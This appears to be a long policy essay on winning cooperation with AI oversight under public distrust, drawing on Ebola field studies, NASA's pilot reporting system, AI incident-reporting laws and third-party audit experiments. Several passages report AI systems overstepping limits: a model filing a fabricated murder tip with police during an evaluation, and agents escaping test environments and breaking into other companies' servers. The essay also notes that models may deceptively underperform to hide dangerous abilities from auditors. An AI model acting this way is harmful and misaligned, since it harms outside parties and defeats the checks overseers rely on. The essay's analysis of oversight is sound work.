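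Identity verification is the measure that most resembles vaccination, because it asks every user it covers to cooperate with a developer they may distrust. Unlike vaccination, it offers most of them little protection in return, so distrust could reduce cooperation even more than it did in Pakistan. Contact-tracing apps, which asked people for personal data mainly to protect others, are probably a better guide to how users will respond.

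## Field experiments on winning cooperation where trust is low

An oversight measure can still work when distrust reduces cooperation, if compulsion or an intermediary makes up for the loss. The pessimistic case assumes that neither can. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 is a hard test of that assumption. It killed over 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Stopping it depended on sick people coming forward and on families letting health workers bury their dead, but many of them thought their government was lying about the disease.

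### Distrust in Monrovia

Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), in *Public health and public trust*, describe a survey of 1,572 adults in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, in December 2014 and early January 2015. Only 24% trusted the government, and 73% thought it was corrupt. The researchers compared people with the most and least trust in the government, after adjusting for neighbourhood, education, income and other characteristics:

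| | Least trusting | Most trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the ban on public gatherings | 74% | 91% |
| Obeyed the night curfew | 87% | 95% |
| Kept chlorinated water at home | 74% | 85% |
| Supported the night curfew | 61% | 91% |
| Supported burial by health workers | 49% | 63% |

Distrustful people were much less likely to support the curfew but only a little less likely to obey it. Some may have obeyed for fear of punishment, since breaking the curfew was illegal. Even among the least trusting, about three-quarters said they had avoided public gatherings.

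The two groups had about the same knowledge of Ebola's symptoms and how it spreads. If anything, the distrustful group knew slightly more. Teaching them the facts would therefore have done little to close the gap in compliance.

Although 73% of people trusted international aid organisations, that trust made no difference to compliance either. This counts against the idea that any trusted intermediary can stand in for a distrusted government.

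These are correlations between survey answers, and people may have exaggerated how careful they were. According to Brown University (2016), the researchers designed the survey to help direct relief and noticed the link with trust only while analysing the results. Hardship may also have caused distrust. People who had seen bodies awaiting collection in the street trusted the government much less. Blair and colleagues suggest a vicious cycle in which distrust led to non-compliance, then to more hardship and more distrust.

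### Meetings and prizes at clinics in Sierra Leone

Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2020, *Building Resilient Health Systems*) began an experiment on government clinics in Sierra Leone about two years before Ebola arrived. They sorted 254 clinics into groups of three similar ones in the same district. Within each group, they randomly chose one clinic for community monitoring and one for a staff competition, and the third carried on as before.

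Community monitoring began with separate meetings for clinic staff and local people. Facilitators from aid organisations showed each side a scorecard of local health problems and asked for complaints. Patients often said staff were rude or didn't listen, while nurses said people stayed away when they were ill. The facilitators then brought both sides together to write and sign an agreement on what each would do, with a deadline and a named person responsible for each promise. They held more meetings after one, three and nine months to check whether people had kept their promises.

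In the competition, the best clinic and the most improved clinic in each district won a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. The researchers kept the scoring criteria secret so that staff wouldn't improve only what earned points.

Neither programme gave clinics extra drugs, staff or equipment. After about a year, people near the clinics in both programmes used government clinics 6% to 7% more than people in the comparison areas and were slightly more satisfied with their care. Under community monitoring, deaths of children under five were also 38% lower.

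Sierra Leone recorded its first Ebola case in May 2014. To see whether the programmes had affected reporting, Christensen and colleagues looked at 160 small administrative areas that each contained one clinic from the experiment. They counted everyone whom health workers recorded as a possible Ebola case between September 2014 and April 2015, including the large majority who tested negative:

| Programme at the local clinic | Areas | Reported cases | Reported cases per area |
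|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 515 | 9.5 |
| Staff competition | 60 | 795 | 13.3 |
| Community monitoring | 46 | 735 | 16.0 |

The researchers compared areas within the matched groups and estimate that the two programmes together raised reported cases by 62%. Community monitoring had the larger estimated effect, at over 70%. The estimated effect of the competition alone could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two programmes.

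Christensen and colleagues give several reasons to think that the increase in reports reflected better reporting rather than more Ebola. People who turned out not to have Ebola also came forward in greater numbers. The programmes had ended before the epidemic, so their meetings could not have spread the virus. Patients are also unlikely to have caught Ebola at the clinics they reported to, because the virus takes at least two days to cause symptoms, and 99% of confirmed patients either had symptoms or took a laboratory test within two days of reporting. A more thorough search for patients is an unlikely explanation too, because the programme areas had no more case workers or Ebola treatment facilities than the other areas.

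Another of their arguments is weaker. They found no difference between areas in the share of reported cases that tests confirmed as Ebola. But about 80% of the weekly counts were zero, and for those weeks they had to assume a share of either 0% or 100%, which could hide a real difference. In the raw totals, tests confirmed 21 of the 515 cases in the comparison areas (4%) and 248 of the 1,530 in the programme areas (16%). People who had Ebola may have been the most afraid to come forward, so greater confidence in clinics may have affected them most. Or the programme areas may have had worse outbreaks by chance, since Ebola spreads in clusters. The programme areas still averaged about a third more unconfirmed cases than the comparison areas, so reporting probably did improve, but perhaps by less than 62%.

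About one in four reported patients died in the comparison areas, and one in seven in the programme areas. Community monitoring accounts for this difference, as about one in ten reported patients died in the areas that had it. The comparison covers only reported patients, so part of the difference could be due to who came forward rather than better care.

The programmes cost $6,375 per clinic, or $1,084 for each additional reported case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that emergency care centres, which the authorities set up after the outbreak began, cost $38,232 for each additional reported case. They calculate that programmes like these are worth funding in advance if the chance of such an epidemic exceeds about 2% to 3%, even without counting the benefits in normal times.

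Community monitoring doesn't always work. In an early trial in Uganda it cut child deaths by a third, but in a later trial there it had weak effects. Christensen and colleagues suggest that child mortality had already fallen a lot by the later trial, which left less to improve. If so, a complaints process may win the most cooperation where the service has obvious faults that its staff can fix.

### Neighbours as messengers in Liberia

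Liberia's Ministry of Health at first sent its own staff door to door to explain how to avoid Ebola. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) reports that residents responded with disbelief and violence. Rumours spread that the government was sending strangers to poison wells. In the Monrovia survey, 38% of people recalled believing in July 2014 that Ebola was a lie to get money from foreign donors.

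The government then recruited volunteers to visit people in their own communities. The volunteers trained for a day or two, wore a T-shirt or badge that identified them with the campaign, and each took responsibility for a few streets. They explained the symptoms, told people where to get care and urged them to follow the rules.

Forty percent of respondents said government health workers had visited them. Tsai and colleagues compared them with people in the same community who reported no visit, adjusting for age, education, income, past voting and other characteristics. Those who reported a visit were 10 percentage points less likely to have attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks, 26 points more likely to support burial by health workers, and 9 points more likely to trust the Ministry of Health. They were about as likely as others to break the curfew.

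Visits were not formally randomised, so this was not an experiment. Canvassers might have avoided hostile households, or people who liked the government might have remembered their visits better. But organisers told canvassers to visit every home, and the canvassers seem to have missed some simply because there were too many. People with and without visits were also similar in most respects, including their 2011 vote, although women were less likely to report a visit.

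The researchers re-interviewed 610 of the same people in March 2015. Those who had been more trusting or compliant in December were no more likely to have received a visit since then, which is evidence against both explanations. Daily hand sanitiser use also rose 12 points more among people with a new visit than among people without one. But the government had lifted the curfew and the ban on gatherings by then, so the second survey could not test compliance with the more burdensome rules.

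This is fairly good evidence that the visits increased cooperation, but weaker evidence that they worked because the canvassers were local. The study did not compare the local canvassers with outsiders making the same visits at the same time. The ministry's staff had failed early in the epidemic, when fewer people had seen the effects of Ebola. *Patterns of Trust and Compliance in the Fight Against Ebola* (Tsai, Blair and Morse, 2015) says that observers were already reporting a dramatic change in attitudes by early September 2014, so outsiders might also have had more success by then.

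Tsai and colleagues base their explanation on about 80 interviews, mainly with people involved in the campaign. Only 30% of residents who received a visit had known the canvassers beforehand, and some canvassers said that neighbours insulted them or threw stones. The canvassers believed they eventually persuaded people because residents could watch them and punish them if they lied. In MIT Political Science's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*, Tsai said they were "like guarantors for a loan." Neighbours could see that the canvassers weren't getting rich from foreign aid. Some canvassers gave out their phone numbers or showed residents where they lived, so that people could find them.

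Aid organisations also ran campaigns in Monrovia. Their visits were associated with better knowledge of Ebola but only weakly with compliance, possibly because aid workers could vouch for the medical facts but had no more influence over the government than residents did. The local volunteers worked for the government and would have had to face their neighbours if it had deceived residents.

### What an AI regulator or developer could supply

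Tsai and colleagues argue that people who distrust an institution may cooperate with it if they can hold its messenger, such as a neighbour, to account. To do that, they need to know where to find the messenger and be able to find out whether the message was false, and the messenger must stand to lose something if it was. The institution also has to be acting in their interest, or a persuasive messenger will lead them into harm.

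It is hard to find messengers whom an AI developer's users already know, because the users live all over the world and the company may have only their email addresses. But many of them use AI at work or school, so a regulator could train people they know there, such as hospital safety officers or union representatives, to explain how to report an AI fault and what happens to a report. The regulator would have more trouble finding a messenger for someone who uses a chatbot alone at home. A developer could email that person, but this would be more like a visit from ministry staff than one from a neighbour.

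Money could also be a problem. Liberia's canvassers told residents that they were unpaid, because people suspected them of profiting from Ebola. They had a strong motive to volunteer, since the disease could kill them too. Few people would explain AI reporting rules without pay, and if a developer paid them, users would have reason to doubt what they said. Users would have less reason to doubt a union representative whose salary comes from members' fees.

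Giving people a way to complain is much easier. A regulator or developer can take complaints online, and a case number would let users follow a complaint without giving their names. But at the clinics in Sierra Leone, facilitators also went out and asked people what was wrong, staff had to answer them face to face, and someone took responsibility for each promise. California's portal commits the authorities to much less, since they can choose whether to review the public's reports. A regulator could get closer to the Sierra Leone programme by holding regular online meetings with users and making developers answer their complaints by a deadline.

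People also need to see that complaining has changed something. Patients in Sierra Leone could notice whether a nurse had become more polite, but users can't easily tell whether a developer has fixed a fault, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. A developer could publish each confirmed fault and its response, and a regulator could have an independent tester check the result. Publishing the test as well would let suspicious users repeat it.

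*The link between the West African Ebola outbreak and health systems*, a systematic review, reports that transparent walls around treatment centres in Liberia increased trust by letting families see inside. Companies that verify identity have no equally simple option, because users can't watch them delete a passport photo.

Local accountability is the hardest of the four to supply, because users scattered across the world can't shame a developer's employees in person. Tsai and colleagues suggest that formal institutions, such as libel laws, or online platforms could in theory serve the same purpose. A developer could deposit money that it would lose if it misused a report, much like an intermediary that agrees to compensate people whose identity it leaks. Users wouldn't need to know each other or live near the company. But someone who distrusts both the developer and the government may not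 believe the developer would lose the money until they have seen it happen.

A hospital safety officer would at least be accountable to the colleagues she sees every day. But if she promised them that a developer would keep their reports confidential, she would be risking her reputation on something she couldn't check. She would be wise to ask for evidence first, and to refuse to vouch for the developer if it gave her none.

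## Incident reporting

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

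The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so anyone who reported a mistake was confessing to the body that could punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. By August the FAA had agreed to let NASA collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

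### What happens to a pilot's report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe these steps:

1. A pilot fills in a form about what happened. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still on it.
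3. If it reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that crews could misread in bad weather.
4. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up details.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It removes everything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.
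6. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts with the lessons other crews can learn from them.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except those about crimes or accidents. It may still hear about a mistake from someone else, such as a controller who saw the plane at the wrong height. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they broke the rule unintentionally, have had no violation in the past five years, and can prove they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or mistakes that show the pilot isn't competent to fly.

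The pilot can prove they filed a report by showing the returned strip, so NASA does not need to keep a list of names that someone could leak or demand. In 2021 the FAA stated that nobody had breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

In the earlier example of the nurse who notices a dangerous dose, an intermediary made reporting safer but didn't reward her for reporting. The aviation system does both, so even a pilot who dislikes the FAA and cares little about other crews has a selfish reason to report.

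### How much pilots report

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, when it received 8,846, they came from these groups:

| Who reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| General aviation pilots, such as private flyers | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
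| Military and other | 672 | 8% |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

Anyone may report, but passengers filed at most 8% of these reports. The system therefore provides good evidence that professionals will report to an intermediary, but little evidence about whether the general public would.

The totals also depend on many things besides trust. Some airlines send NASA copies of staff reports from their own systems. Although NASA was a neutral recipient, air traffic controllers rarely reported until they got a separate programme, which began sending copies to NASA in November 2009. Their reports then rose from about 1% of NASA's yearly intake to about 10%, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

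NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, slightly fewer than the 107,879 in 2019. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed a projected 52% rise between 2020 and 2023, but far fewer planes flew in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. NASA has no power to correct the hazards it hears about, but it has issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA (2021) stresses that the system is for learning from mistakes, not for whistleblowing or enforcement, so an engineer who thinks their employer is hiding a danger needs a different system.

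The FAA ran its own programme for less than a year before NASA took over, so we don't know how many pilots would eventually have reported to the FAA. Still, the fifty years of reports to NASA are strong evidence that incident reporting can work even when people distrust the regulator.

AI has no exact equivalent of the leniency promised to pilots who report incidents. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no licence to lose, so such a promise would not benefit them. It would matter more to a doctor who relied on a wrong answer from an AI system, or an engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet.

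### When distrust adds reports

Many people distrust vaccines. Since 1990, the United States has collected reports of vaccine side effects through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run together. Health workers must report certain problems that follow a vaccination, and anyone else may report any problem. Nobody has to show that the vaccine caused it. The doctor James Laidler tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and staff deleted it only after contacting Laidler and getting his permission.

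Accepting every report helps VAERS catch side effects that nobody expected. In April 2021 the authorities recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare kind of blood clot among the nearly seven million people who had received it. The clots stood out because they came with an unusually low platelet count.

A heart attack doesn't stand out in this way. Many people have one every day, so some will have one shortly after a vaccination by chance. Someone who distrusts vaccines is more likely to blame the vaccine and report it. Lawsuits can also add reports. In a 2006 study in *Pediatrics*, Goodman and Nordin found that a growing number of VAERS reports came from litigation over vaccine injuries, including many of the reports about autism. The steep rise in reports in 2021 is poor evidence of distrust, because most adults were being vaccinated and health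 workers had been told to report more kinds of problems.

The same thing could happen with chatbots. Suppose that in one year a chatbot causes 100 of its users to have a breakdown, while another 10,000 users have one for unrelated reasons. Users who trust the developer report 10% of the first kind and 0.1% of the second. Users who distrust it report 20% and 1%. All these numbers are invented:

| | Reports of breakdowns the chatbot caused | Reports of unrelated breakdowns | Total | Share that are correct |
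|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users trust the developer | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Users distrust the developer | 20 | 100 | 120 | 17% |

Distrust doubles the number of correct reports in this case, but it could still leave the regulator knowing less. If the regulator has time to investigate only 20 reports and picks them at random, it will find 10 real cases when users trust the developer and about three when they don't. It might also conclude from the sixfold rise in reports that an unchanged chatbot had become six times as dangerous.

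Reports about AI could be easier for a regulator to sort than reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), because the developer often has a record of the conversation. The record would quickly expose made-up reports. It would be less help in deciding whether a conversation caused a breakdown, because the regulator would have to compare users with similar people who hadn't used the chatbot. The regulator would also need access to the conversation. Users will share it only if they trust the regulator with it, but a law could require the developer to hand it over.

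### Who must report AI incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report incidents if they have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount only the largest models need. They normally report to the Office of Emergency Services, but they must report the most urgent incidents to an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the penalty for breaking the law is up to $1 million per violation.

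The public can use the same Cal OES portal, but the law covers few of the incidents they might report. Anyone filing a report has to explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident. A death counts if it results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from loss of control of the model. Otherwise the harm must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If someone died after following a chatbot's medical advice, the death probably wouldn't qualify.

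She might also worry about where her report would go. The law exempts reports from public records requests, but the state may pass them to the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. It must first consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law doesn't list the reporter's privacy. Other laws may protect her, but NASA's promise to remove a pilot's name is much easier to understand and believe.

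A developer can't punish covered employees for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The largest developers must also let them report these dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. An employee who distrusts the company has good reason to go to the attorney general instead, though some may hesitate after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

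The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more kinds of harm. Under the Act, serious incidents include a death, serious damage to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, must report these incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

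The European law also puts a reporting duty on businesses that use high-risk systems. For example, an employer that finds its hiring software has broken discrimination law must tell both the supplier and the authorities. This matters because a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The employer knows about the software, but may not want to admit the discrimination.

There are no official figures yet on how many AI incident reports come from the public, from staff and from companies. California will publish its first annual report in 2027, and Johnson (2025) notes that the report will not name the models involved. NASA also removes the names of companies, but because there are thousands of aircraft operators, this protects reporters without hiding much from the public. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so people who distrust them may see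 the missing names as a favour to the industry. California could hide who reported an incident and still name the model.

Public databases name companies, but the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository rely heavily on news stories, so they mostly record what journalists have already found. Stanford HAI counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, while NASA received an average of 408 aviation safety reports per working day in 2023. The comparison is rough, since one incident can produce many reports and most aviation reports describe near misses. But a database that relies on news stories will tend to leave out near misses.

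### The false murder tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, written as if by someone who had seen a person matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages, including the police department's page for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade the model to "submit anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms.

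The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. On 28 September, Anthropic found out what had happened. It told the police on 7 October and published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

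Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. Deadlines like California's start when the developer discovers an incident, so even a much stricter one could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. California's law also did not require a report, because the tip injured nobody and was far from catastrophic.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their own records only after Anthropic told them it was there. The tip read like a vague message from a person, so no member of the public could have reported the incident sooner, however much they trusted the authorities. If the model had been required to identify itself on every form and give an address for complaints, the police could have objected in July, provided someone had checked the spam.

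Anthropic had the best chance of catching the tip. It had the record of what its model did from the first night, so an automatic alert whenever a model submitted a form could have brought the tip to someone's attention the next morning. A rule that stopped the model before it submitted the form would have prevented the tip altogether. Either safeguard would have worked just as well even if everyone in Philadelphia distrusted Anthropic.

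A report from one company can also prompt another developer to check its own models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI's disclosure was the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never got from the other airline. But a search for break-ins during cybersecurity tests would not have found a false tip from a different kind of test.

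That search also missed a break-in of the kind it was looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A developer can report everything it knows and still leave out a lot, and preparing for an outsider's inspection can reveal incidents that its own search missed.

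Anthropic's openness also brought it headlines and a rebuke that a competitor would have avoided by never searching its records. People who already distrust AI developers may think worse of the one that discloses the most. If so, companies have a reason not to look for incidents when disclosure is voluntary. A law requiring every large developer to search for such incidents would remove some of the advantage of not knowing about them. It would also have to cover incidents much less serious than those California's law covers.

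### Whose trust matters

Whether distrust stops a report depends on who makes it and where it goes:

| Report | Whom the reporter has to trust | Can a law compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to regulator | Neither, if the penalty is large enough | Yes, if someone can detect concealment |
| Business that uses AI to regulator | Neither, if the penalty is large enough | Yes, though it may hide its own mistakes |
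| Staff to the developer's internal channel | The developer | Hardly, since few others know what they saw |
| Staff to regulator | The regulator and the courts that would protect them | Hardly, for the same reason |
| User to developer | The developer | No |
| User or bystander to regulator or intermediary | Whoever receives the report | No |

Distrust of the developer directly discourages only reports that go to the developer. Losing those reports matters because the developer can usually fix a fault faster than anyone else, but a second channel can recover many of them. The aviation system suggests that professionals will use such a channel if it protects them. Distrust of the developer may even increase reports to a regulator, including mistaken ones.

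Distrust of whoever receives the reports is more damaging. Many Americans distrust the federal government, and California may share with it the reports that the public submits through the state's portal. To get more of these reports, a state could promise by law to remove the reporter's name before sharing anything, and have a body with no regulatory role receive them.

Compulsion works best for incidents that leave a record on the developer's computers, as in Philadelphia. It can't replace witnesses when the harm happens outside those records. A developer can see that its chatbot recommended a dose, but not that the patient took it and died. A relative has to report that, and is more likely to do so if earlier reports visibly led to action. In Sierra Leone, more people came forward with possible Ebola where clinics had made promises to local residents and followed up on them.

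## Audits

An audit can find a fault before it does any harm, whereas people usually report an incident after something has gone wrong. An audit can also reassure hospitals, insurers and the public, but only if they believe the auditor. Distrust of AI developers makes it harder for audits to reassure people, but it has much less effect on whether audits find faults.

### Finding faults

AI developers have let two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some of their models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These fixes made the models safer whether or not the public knew about the tests.

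Outsiders can also investigate after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the two organisations' findings helped reveal the scale of the attack, although they called their investigation "brief".

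An auditor needs access to the evidence and a reason to report faults honestly. Someone with power over the developer also has to act on the report, so at least that person has to believe it. Pollution audits in India did not meet all of these conditions, because the auditors had no reason to be honest and the regulator knew it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat contains three of the country's five most polluted rivers. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements usually cost, so auditors were probably making up some of the measurements. The regulator considered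 the reports useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for a treatment with four parts:

1. The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
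2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how accurate these checks showed the readings to be.

The agency also made surprise visits to some of the other plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

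Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a reading far below it would have looked suspicious. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants to be over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually were.

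The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives and not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for large violations. They presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to get reliable reports.

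The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

The Gujarat audits worked because the regulator could rely on them and could punish plants, and nobody had to persuade the public that they were honest. Similarly, an AI audit could make a model safer even if most people dismissed it as a whitewash, provided that a regulator took it seriously and could act on it.

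### Honest auditors for AI

AI developers currently have a lot of control over their auditors. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

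A regulator could adopt all four parts of the Gujarat system. It could assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, have a second team repeat some of their tests, and reward the auditors whose results were confirmed.

The random checks would be good at exposing an auditor who lied often. If each test has a 20% chance of being repeated, the second team has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten falsified tests. But an auditor who falsifies only one test has an 80% chance of avoiding a repeat. One false reading among hundreds did limited damage in Gujarat, but a single false result in an AI audit might hide a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The second team should therefore always repeat the tests for the worst dangers.

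Repeating a test is also harder with an AI model. The agency in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant, but a developer may have changed its model since the first test. For a repeat test, the developer would have to keep a copy of the version that the auditor tested.

Even an honest auditor can be wrong about an AI model. Brundage and colleagues expect that future models may deliberately give deceptive answers or perform badly, for example to hide a dangerous ability from a tester. Better pay and random assignment would not help, because a second team could be fooled in the same way.

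### How much an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers, along with details of how the developer trained it, records of how the company makes safety decisions, and staff they can interview. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how the company uses AI internally, because a model can do damage before any customer has used it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

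Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A thief could use details of a company's security, and a terrorist could use a list of questions that get past a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive for the auditors to see directly.

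How much confidence an audit deserves depends on how much the auditors checked for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear:

| Level | What the audit involves | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the developer | Yes. They recommend it for the most capable AI in general |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's word, and a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
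| 3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checks than at level 2 | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet |

This scale matters for public trust because someone who distrusts OpenAI mainly worries that it will deceive people, and only a level 4 audit could rule that out. Until such audits are possible, an auditor who gives a leading developer a clean report is still partly taking its word. An honest auditor would point out this limit, which a distrustful reader would be right to notice.

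### Private auditors or public bodies

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both companies and non-profits, to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do it alone. An auditor that works with several developers can also compare them and spread good practice.

One proposal for keeping auditors honest is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Under the same proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before taking a job with a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor.

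The model for the non-profit is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies under a 2002 law. But the board did not change who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Gujarat's regulator could already ban dishonest auditors, yet nearly a third of audit readings there falsely showed compliance. The power to withdraw accreditation is therefore unlikely to be enough unless someone regularly checks the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues recognise the payment problem and call for urgent work on alternatives.

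Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, and these organisations could gain from a market in private audits. This is a reason to compare the proposal with one that gives more of the work to governments, though not a reason to dismiss it.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines how nine industries, mostly in the United States, arrange their audits. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when accidents could be catastrophic, risks are uncertain, and auditors need to see sensitive information, and when there are few companies to audit. They do so for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, for example, while private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices, which are less dangerous and far more numerous.

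Advanced AI comes from a few companies and could be very dangerous, but some parts of an audit are more sensitive than others. Stein and colleagues therefore divide the work:

| What the auditor examines | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have well-established methods |
| How well it protects its models and data | Mostly private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have well-established methods |
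| The model's answers to standard tests | Private auditors under public oversight | The tests need little sensitive information |
| Critical dangers that require access to the model's inner workings | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | Mistakes could be catastrophic, and results could help an attacker |

They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this, many of them technical specialists. They based the estimate on a generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so it may now be too low.

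Stein and colleagues' method shows what other industries do, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure how effective the audits were. Under this method, a public body that inspects nuclear plants badly still counts in favour of public inspection.

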